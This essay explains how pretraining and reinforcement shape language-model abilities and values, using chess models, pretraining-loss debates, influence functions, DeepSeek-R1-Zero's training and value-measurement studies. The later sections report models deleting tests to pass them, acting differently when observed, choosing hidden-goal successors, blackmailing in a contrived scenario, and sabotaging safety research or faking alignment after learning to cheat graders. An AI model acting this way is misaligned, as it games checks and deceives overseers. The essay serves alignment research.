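The training stages of a large language model are hard to separate, because nobody knows exactly what the pretraining text contained and training many versions is too expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* therefore uses small models that read and write only chess moves, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens and four tokens per move. Models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pretrained on games people had played online. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move.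 Finally, reinforcement learning trained them on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for playing the whole solution correctly and 0 for any mistake.

The researchers removed every pretraining game that contained a position from the later puzzles, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement, two properties of the pretrained model predicted the results. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher at any given amount of reinforcement, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as that amount increased. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement compute.

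The researchers combined these findings in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the reinforcement compute. C₀ is fixed at 10²⁰ operations as a reference amount. The functions f and g are fitted to the data.

The formula doesn't separate pretraining's contribution from reinforcement's, though it looks like a sum of the two. The term f(L) is the predicted score after 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement, so it already includes much of reinforcement's effect, and the slope g depends on pretraining. With invented values, if g is 5 points for a briefly pretrained model and 10 for one pretrained longer, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement adds 10 points to the first model's score and 20 to the second's. This is the same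 kind of interaction as in the two-by-two table, except that here each stage varies in amount instead of being present or absent.

We can still ask how best to split a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement when we can't divide the credit between them. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The fitted formula puts the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice. A weak pretrained model gains little from reinforcement, so a small budget is better used for pretraining, but pretraining brings diminishing returns as the budget grows.

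The best split also depends on the choice of score. The percentages are for success at the first attempt. In the larger models, success within 16 attempts barely changed during reinforcement and sometimes fell slightly, so by that measure extra compute was often better used for pretraining. The percentages are shares of operations, and would be larger as shares of chip time.

In chess, the researchers could track the probability of every legal move. If reinforcement only sharpened the model's preferences, it would raise each probability to some power and rescale the results. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. The order never changes, and an unlikely correct move becomes even less likely.

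Sharpening described only part of the change. On easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which sharpening can't do. Reinforcement also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why success over many attempts hardly improved.

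Under Yue's test with large k, many of these discoveries would count as things the model could already do, because a move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 128. The models' searches grew broader but not deeper, and the models still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

The researchers found a similar result outside chess. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text and saved 14 copies at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Copies with lower loss again did better after reinforcement, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the general pattern but not the particular percentages. The largest budget in the chess calculations, 10²¹ operations, is about one ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4. Reinforcement on puzzles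 with one correct answer is also narrower than reinforcement on open-ended work.

### Pretraining loss in released models

In late 2026 two leading companies published data that allow a rough comparison for much larger models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He proposed that companies track progress by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

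He suggested that companies use the measure, along with others, to set limits on new models. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The decline was far from steady. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data and found a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards.

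OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though loss changed little (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so an estimate of reinforcement's contribution made in 2025 may be wrong for the models of late 2026.

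Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the sharing of such data, but objected that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement at all. His evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the scores:

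| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal within this group | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal within this group | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal within this group | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The OpenAI models roughly fill three of the four cells in a two-by-two table of pretraining and post-training. Improving only GPT-4o's pretraining gives roughly GPT-4.5, which scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Adding more post-training to a base with about the same loss as GPT-4o's gives o3, which scores 22 points higher. The fourth cell would be a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's post-training, but Kaplan's figures don't include one, so we can't calculate the interaction between the two stages. We also can't express the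 gains as shares of the whole score, because the index has no meaningful zero.

The figures are still strong evidence that models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability. They don't show that reinforcement would have achieved as much with weaker pretraining, and the chess results suggest it wouldn't have. Everything in the table is compatible with Pachocki's view of these techniques as ways to harness a pretrained intelligence.

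The 22 points also don't measure reinforcement alone, since post-training includes prediction too. o1 and o3 think at length before answering, which adds computing at test time. OpenAI measured its losses on held-out data from its own code. Nearly equal losses suggest that two models had similar pretraining but don't prove that they share a base. Further training on new material could also improve abilities that the loss measurement doesn't cover.

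Epoch AI found that scores on its index began to rise faster in 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement. They also changed many other things in the same period, so the timing is weaker evidence than the comparison at equal loss.

Losses from different companies aren't comparable, as Faisal notes in summarising Kaplan's post, because each uses its own data and units. One reason is that companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a document, for a total loss of 1,000. If one model's tokenizer cuts it into 500 tokens and the other's into 400, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz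 doubts, though OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

Kaplan concluded that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but no maximum. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists two further objections from Kaplan's post. Companies could change their measured loss by rearranging training or reformatting the evaluation, and a limit on pretraining could push them to use more reinforcement, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan wants to replace the loss limit with a combination of a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

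### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Comparisons between stages don't reveal which documents or rollouts mattered. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. If f is the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, and z is the example, the influence is

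−∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss on z fastest, and ∇f is the direction that increases f fastest. The matrix H describes how the total loss curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse converts a small push from the example into how far the parameters would move. A positive influence means giving the example more weight would make the answer more likely.

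Influence functions can be applied to a model with a single parameter that learns the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. They predict that removing the 9 would lower the parameter by 4/3, to about 3.67, but the true new average is 3. The prediction is poor because removing one of three examples is a large change. With a million examples, the error would be about one millionth of the predicted change.

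For a model with 10¹⁰ parameters, H has 10²⁰ entries, far too many to compute, so researchers use approximations. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential texts often shared words with the answer in smaller models, but were more often related to it in meaning in larger ones.

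*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied the method to reasoning. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, they rarely contained it, but many showed how to do the same kind of calculation. This suggests that pretraining supplies general methods as well as memorised answers. If reinforcement mainly elicits abilities, it would have to draw on methods like these.

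The mathematics assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which large models generally haven't reached. Searching trillions of tokens also takes a lot of compute, so researchers examine a sample of the pretraining data and can miss the most important documents.

A deeper problem is that the separate influences of redundant documents may not add up to their combined influence. If a thousand documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero, but removing all thousand might erase the fact from the model. This happens because each contribution depends on what else is present, which is also why last-added credits fail to add up to the total score.

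Reinforcement is harder still, because the model generates its own training data. Without one lucky success at step 100, it might have written different rollouts from step 101 onward. An ordinary influence function holds the later rollouts fixed, so it captures what the model learned directly from the success but not the discoveries that success led to. Measuring those would require rerunning reinforcement from step 100 without the success, using enough seeds to distinguish the effect of removing it from chance.

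## One model measured in every way: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is one of the few large models whose developer has published enough numbers to apply nearly every measure to one training run. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 alongside the better-known R1. The company made it by training V3-Base, the pretrained model behind its V3 chatbot, with reinforcement alone, skipping the usual supervised fine-tuning. The training therefore divides into one long stage of prediction and one short stage of reinforcement. The division is clean except that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

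The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the pretraining, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the reinforcement. The second paper later appeared in Nature as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential" in the field.

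### The training run

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. It didn't score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs.

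DeepSeek's version of GRPO calculates each attempt's weight by subtracting the group's mean score from the attempt's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If eight of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, it gets 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so a rare success has a larger effect. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from V3-Base.

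The run lasted 10,400 steps, which gives 10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 rollouts.

### Compute and data

Pretraining V3 took 2,664,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and extending the length of text it could handle took another 119,000. To train R1-Zero with reinforcement, DeepSeek ran 512 of the same chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Reinforcement therefore took 3.5% of the combined 2,884,000 chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, reinforcement cost about $200,000 and prediction about $5.6 million. Neither total includes trial runs, such as DeepSeek's first test of the method on a model with 30 billion parameters.

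The share of operations is less certain because it depends on rollout length. The finished R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens on contest problems from 2024, so 8,000 tokens per rollout is a reasonable guess for R1-Zero's training. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

- Pretraining took 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Reinforcement generated about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ tokens and took 8 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 4.3 × 10¹⁰ = 1.3 × 10²² operations.
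- Reinforcement's share is about 0.4%.

The average rollout can't have been more than five times as long as guessed, because DeepSeek cut rollouts off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 afterwards. If every rollout had reached the limit, reinforcement would have generated 211 billion tokens and used 1.9% of the operations.

Reinforcement's share of chip time is about nine times its share of operations, which fits other developers' reports that generation is slow. By these figures, the chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 3.5% in reinforcement, close to the 3% that Denain and Wu treat as typical for reinforcement in their appendix.

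The paper's figures for the number of distinct questions don't agree. The run used 332,800 questions, counting repeats, and the paper describes this as 1.6 passes over the data, which implies 208,000 distinct questions. But its list of reasoning questions adds up to between 80,000 and 88,000, which would mean about four passes.

### Information

At one bit per rollout, the scores supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. Thinking Machines did the same calculation and predicted that a low-rank LoRA update could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

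One bit per rollout is only a rough ceiling. If both rewards are all-or-nothing, their sum can take three values and carry up to 1.58 bits, which raises the total to 8.4 million bits. But once the model has learned to use the tags, the reward for using them is nearly always the same and adds almost nothing. When a question has a single right answer, 16 attempts give at most 16 different answers, of which one or none is right. That allows at most 17 patterns of correctness, or 4.1 bits per group. If every question were of this kind, the run's total would be about 1.4 million bits. The programming questions don't have a single right answer, because many different programs can pass the same tests.

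Pretraining offered about 15 trillion bits by Thinking Machines' estimate of 1 bit per token, or 44 trillion by Ord's estimate of 3. Reinforcement's share is therefore between 0.000003% and 0.00006%. V3 could not have kept all of that text, because at 2 bits per parameter, its 671 billion parameters could store only about 1.3 trillion bits. The reinforcement scores would make up at most 0.0006% of that capacity.

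### Weights

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the released weights of V3-Base and R1-Zero and found that 86.0% of the parameters were unchanged. The other 14%, about 94 billion parameters, had changed.

It is hard to predict how many more changes a stricter tolerance would reveal. Making the tolerance a thousand times tighter lowered the unchanged share only from 68.5% to 68.1% for a smaller DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, a much smaller drop than for the PPO model mentioned earlier. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's computation and storage. If the released weights passed through that format, its coarse rounding may have hidden more small changes.

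The unchanged share also depends on the length of the run. *Sparsity Curse* reports that it falls as reinforcement continues. Zhu and colleagues found that only 36 to 38% of stored values were exactly equal before and after reinforcement in the two versions of Nvidia's ProRL model, which had an unusually long run. But the unchanged share levelled off at around 80% in a model that Mukherjee's team followed through training. R1-Zero had over twenty times as many steps as that model.

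Mukherjee's team didn't report a rank for this pair. The count of changed parameters doesn't show how much they changed, so it can't be used to check Byrnes's guess that reinforcement makes up 0.01% of the change to the weights.

### Behaviour

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the choice of problems alone could shift the final score by several points.

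V3's pretraining text runs to July 2024 and could include discussions of the 2024 problems. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but paraphrases could have survived. Still, memorised solutions are unlikely to explain most of the score, because R1-Zero also solved 88.1% of the problems in a Chinese competition held after the text was collected, while the V3 chatbot solved 43.2%.

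Part of the gain comes from longer reasoning. Accuracy and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. Extra computing at test time helped GPT-4o less. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers from GPT-4o and took the most common one, its AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

The effect of reinforcement was very different on other tests:

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
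| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Hard questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Following instructions about format (IF-Eval) | 58.6 | 46.6 |

The gain on obscure facts is surprising for a model trained mainly on reasoning problems. The most likely explanation is that longer thinking helped it recall facts from pretraining. Reinforcement made the model worse at following instructions.

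The model's style also changed in ways DeepSeek had not directly rewarded. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning. DeepSeek suspects this happened because the pretraining text was mainly in those two languages. If so, pretraining and reinforcement learning both contributed to the mixing.

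For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency steadily worsened without this reward and stayed stable with it, but the reward slightly lowered programming scores.

### The measures side by side

For the AIME row, we assume that a model trained only by reinforcement would score zero. Reinforcement then gets no credit if we add it first and 62.3 of the 77.9 points if we add it last. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 31.2 points.

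| Measure | Prediction | Reinforcement | Reinforcement's share | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2,783,000 | 101,000 | 3.5% | Excludes trial runs |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% | Rollout length; at most 1.9% |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 43 billion | 0.3% | Rollout length; at most 1.4% |
| Bits offered | 15 to 44 trillion | 1.4 to 8.4 million | 0.000003 to 0.00006% | Bits per token and per score |
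| Bits the model could store | 1.3 trillion | At most 8.4 million | At most 0.0006% | Storage per parameter |
| Parameters changed | Nearly all | 14% | None, as the changes overlap | Rounding and tolerance |
| AIME 2024 score | 15.6 points alone | 62.3 points added | 0%, 40% or 80% | Rule for dividing credit; only 30 problems |

The largest share in the table is more than ten million times the smallest. The shares don't contradict one another, because each is a fraction of a different quantity, and some of them are related by simple arithmetic.

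Dividing the chip-hours by the number of rollouts gives about 69 chip-seconds per rollout. With the same amount of chip time, pretraining processed about 106,000 tokens, which offered between 100,000 and 300,000 bits, while the rollout's score offered about one bit. This difference in bits per chip-second accounts for the whole gap between the chip-hour and information rows.

The weights row is much larger than the information row because a single score can change billions of parameters. The 94 billion changed parameters work out to almost 18,000 for each of the 5.3 million bits, but the model did not learn something separate in each parameter.

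The gap between information and behaviour depends on what the model had already learned in pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts pretrained language models, which need only a small adjustment, with older systems that learned Atari games by reinforcement from scratch. Those systems needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from the scores, including how to interpret images. The uneven results on the other tests also fit Millidge's view that reinforcement does not generalise far by itself.

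Two of DeepSeek's other experiments support this explanation. In one, the company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with nearly the same reinforcement settings, and the model reached only 47.0% on AIME. The two base models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it shows that similar reinforcement can produce very different results on different base models.

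In the other experiment, DeepSeek collected correct and readable rollouts from R1-Zero, had people and V3 polish them, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of them. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0% on AIME, so a small amount of prediction reproduced about 70% of the gain from 5.3 million rollouts. As in the experiments by Sheng and colleagues, copying good solutions took far less training than finding them. The table lists the gain as due either to reinforcement alone or to reinforcement and pretraining together, but the last step in training this fine-tuned model was prediction.

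### Missing measurements

None of the rows measures the model's values. AIME tests whether the model can solve math problems, and mixing languages is a stylistic habit that is weak evidence of how the model would treat people. R1-Zero's rewards also didn't include human preferences, so the run provides no evidence about the effects of reinforcement based on them.

DeepSeek's safety tests cover R1, not R1-Zero. Without DeepSeek's external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 36.4% for the V3 chatbot. The difference can't all be attributed to reinforcement, because R1 went through two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement, the second of which rewarded harmlessness, and V3 had its own post-training. A fair test would give V3-Base and R1-Zero the same dangerous requests, though a base model's tendency to continue text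 instead of answering would still complicate the comparison.

The case is also old, and developers have since moved towards larger shares for reinforcement. If DeepSeek had used as much chip time on R1-Zero's reinforcement as on V3's pretraining, with the same chip time per rollout, it could have run about 146 million rollouts. Reinforcement's share of chip time would have risen from 3.5% to 50%, but at one bit per rollout, its share of the information would still have been at most 0.001%. The AIME score could have risen by at most another 22 points.

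## Which measures bear on a model's values

DeepSeek's published tests of R1-Zero show what the model can do, but not which of two things it would choose when it can do both equally well. Measuring a model's values requires offering it that choice. Researchers have done this with models that differ in one part of their training, so we can check whether measures of compute, data, bits or weight changes would have predicted the results.

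### A test for a value

In the earlier example, a model can either repair a faulty program or delete the test that exposes the fault. A researcher would first ask for each directly. Suppose the model succeeds at the repair in 95% of attempts and at the deletion in 99%. When the researcher asks only for a program that passes its tests, the model deletes the test in 30% of attempts. Lack of skill could explain about 5 of those 30 percentage points, and the other 25 look like a preference.

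A value also has to be stable, so the researcher repeats the experiment with different wording, with higher stakes, and with and without signs that somebody is watching. If the model deletes the test 30% of the time when the prompt mentions no reviewer and 2% of the time when it mentions one, the model lacks a stable preference for honest work and may instead have one for not getting caught. The researcher should also ask the model what it would do in this situation and compare the answer with what it did.

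Wording includes even the order of the options. Tice and colleagues asked each of their 4,174 questions in eight formats: four layouts, each with the two answers in both orders. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model can build a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly follows its own. A model that always picks the first option would get a misaligned rate of 50%. A model that firmly prefers the misaligned action on half the questions and the aligned action on the rest would get the same rate, so the average alone can't distinguish the two.

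*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether a prompt looks like a test. In the open OLMo models, a signal of this kind was already present after pretraining. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the post-trained direction in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Post-training strengthened the signal more than it strengthened the signal's link to what the models wrote. A model that never mentions a test may therefore still have an internal sign of one.

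A refusal can look like a moderate opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Some models' answers became much more neutral after fine-tuning on conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers that resembled refusals. Asking such a model to divide a fixed budget between border guards and visa offices might reveal a preference that its refusals hide.

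A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may be deferring to the user, or it may not know the right answer. Asking the same question without the user's opinion helps to distinguish the two. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks this kind of deference through training and also marks models that fail a comprehension check.

Style can also distort measures of a model's values. A model that has learned a warm tone may seem more caring to a judge who reads only its prose, even if it would make the same decisions as a blunter model. Researchers can reduce this risk by scoring actions, or by writing the options being compared in the same tone.

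No single test can represent a model's values as a whole. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between tests. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15 to 21% expected by chance. This suggests that models have some general tendency towards good or bad conduct, but most of the variation is specific to particular tests.

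### Twenty bits to choose a goal

The commenter on Byrnes's post argued that goals might take very little information to specify. Suppose pretraining has made a model able to represent a million characters or goals, all equally likely to guide its behaviour. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. With a billion candidates, it would take about 30 bits.

In the earlier worked example, pretraining offered 3 × 10¹³ bits and reinforcement at most 10⁷. The 20 bits needed for the choice are less than a trillionth of the pretraining figure, but reinforcement could supply up to 500,000 times that many. Most scores carry little information about any particular question, but even at 0.03 bits per rollout, about 700 rollouts could supply 20 bits. A tiny share of the information could therefore be enough for reinforcement to set a model's goals.

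Pretraining determines which characters and goals the model can represent and how likely each one is when reinforcement begins. Selecting a helpful character takes one bit if its probability is already one half, and about 30 bits if its probability is one in a billion. If the model can't represent a goal at all, training has to build it, which could take far more.

Pretraining also determines the relative likelihood of characters that behave identically during reinforcement. One character might repair programs because it wants them to work, and another because it wants approval. If both always pass the tests, a passing score is equally likely from either. So if pretraining made the first character ten times as likely as the second, it will still be ten times as likely after a million passing scores.

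These calculations simplify what happens in a network, because gradient updates don't explicitly calculate odds and characters may blend into one another. But some results on reasoning fit the idea that training can bring out existing patterns with little information. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes work in which weak or even random rewards significantly improved mathematical reasoning, although random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. The survey attributes this to reinforcement activating valid ways of reasoning that the pretrained model already had, such as working through a problem in code. These results concern abilities, and values may behave differently.

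### Changing the pretraining text

Tice's team tested how much pretraining affects a model's default behaviour. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version received ordinary text, and another received text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

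The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the test questions, with roughly 2,800 documents for each of those questions and none for the rest. The table gives the share of answers in which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
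| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The 6% in the last row shows that the model hadn't just learned the answers to particular questions. But the ordinary model's rates are close to what random choices would give, so the documents about well-behaved AIs may have given a clear preference to a model that had only a weak one, rather than reversed a firm preference for misconduct.

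Going from 45% to 9% lowers the odds of the misaligned action by a factor of about eight, or three bits. By the selection argument, reinforcement that rewarded the aligned action would then need to supply about three fewer bits to reach the same final odds.

All four versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and DPO, on 270,000 pairs of answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. As with abilities, the effect of one training stage depends on what the other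 stages contain.

This doesn't show that pretraining generally outweighs post-training. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training also included no policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The team had enough compute for only one pretraining run per version, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each. They tested single choices in written questions, not behavior in long tasks.

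Later results are mixed on whether such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one project in which the benefits of synthetic documents persisted through reinforcement. In another, the benefits tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and the documents brought no clear improvement on realistic tests of chat and agentic work.

### Changing what follows pretraining

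Bhatia's team started from four released base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tracked the opinions in the models' answers during post-training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified the answers, and two authors checked a hundred of its classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, the collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The models were copying the data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.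 Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views on immigration.

The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference model, to two popular sets of preference data. They conclude that this stage rarely changes a model's values, but their results vary by topic. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13, but on climate change PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

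The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or writing style. To test the effect of preferences between opposing opinions, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO's penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model prevented a shift, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When the researchers reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the earlier fine-tuning had produced a model that seldom took that stance.

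Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. It applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models. The two versions of each model behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task that allowed cheating. The result surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

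These results favour prediction under the loss rule and the author rule, but they favour post-training when sorted by stage. Under the score rule, WildChat belongs in the mixed column, because OpenAI had used human preferences to train the model that wrote its answers. So reinforcing one model can affect the values of another that learns only by prediction.

Gemini's fine-tuning data also contains rollouts. Google DeepMind's team reports in its next update that removing rollouts with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Of these traits, only blackmail is clearly a candidate for a value. If a model can still show a trait after the examples that display it are removed from its training data, counting bad examples is a poor way to predict what a model will learn.

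*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measures how often a model gives in to a user's opinion separately from which questions it gives in on. Across 29 series of models, the frequency rose in some and fell in others during post-training, with a median change of 0.11. The pattern across questions, however, formed almost entirely during post-training. The base models' patterns had a median similarity of 0.03 to the final ones, and none exceeded 0.31. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 series, the similarity was 0.39 to 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 to 0.97 after DPO, and later reinforcement changed it little.

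In OLMo 2 32B, by contrast, most of the pattern formed during reinforcement with verifiable rewards. So reinforcement can also set a model's values, not just supervised fine-tuning. The measure somewhat favours later stages, because a model's similarity to its final version must reach 1 by the end of training.

Most of these experiments follow one order of stages, so a stage's effect can include what the model inherited from earlier ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this with five paths:

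- supervised fine-tuning alone
- fine-tuning followed by DPO
- fine-tuning followed by GRPO
- fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO

The earlier stages normally use balanced data, so most models enter the last stage with no strong preference. Even this design can't show what reinforcement would do without fine-tuning, because every model first has to learn to answer with an option number.

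A survey of released models separates the training stages less well. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measures ten value scores in 106 models and relates them to size, model family and whether a model is a base or chat version. The base-or-chat variable combines the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement.

### Changing the reward

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement to train models on programming tasks with graders that could be exploited. The models learned to cheat, and some began to sabotage safety research and pretend to agree with their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault spreads into generally bad conduct.

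Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and included hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Training took only 24 updates, each on four problems. If the model made 16 attempts at each problem, the scores carried at most about 1,500 bits.

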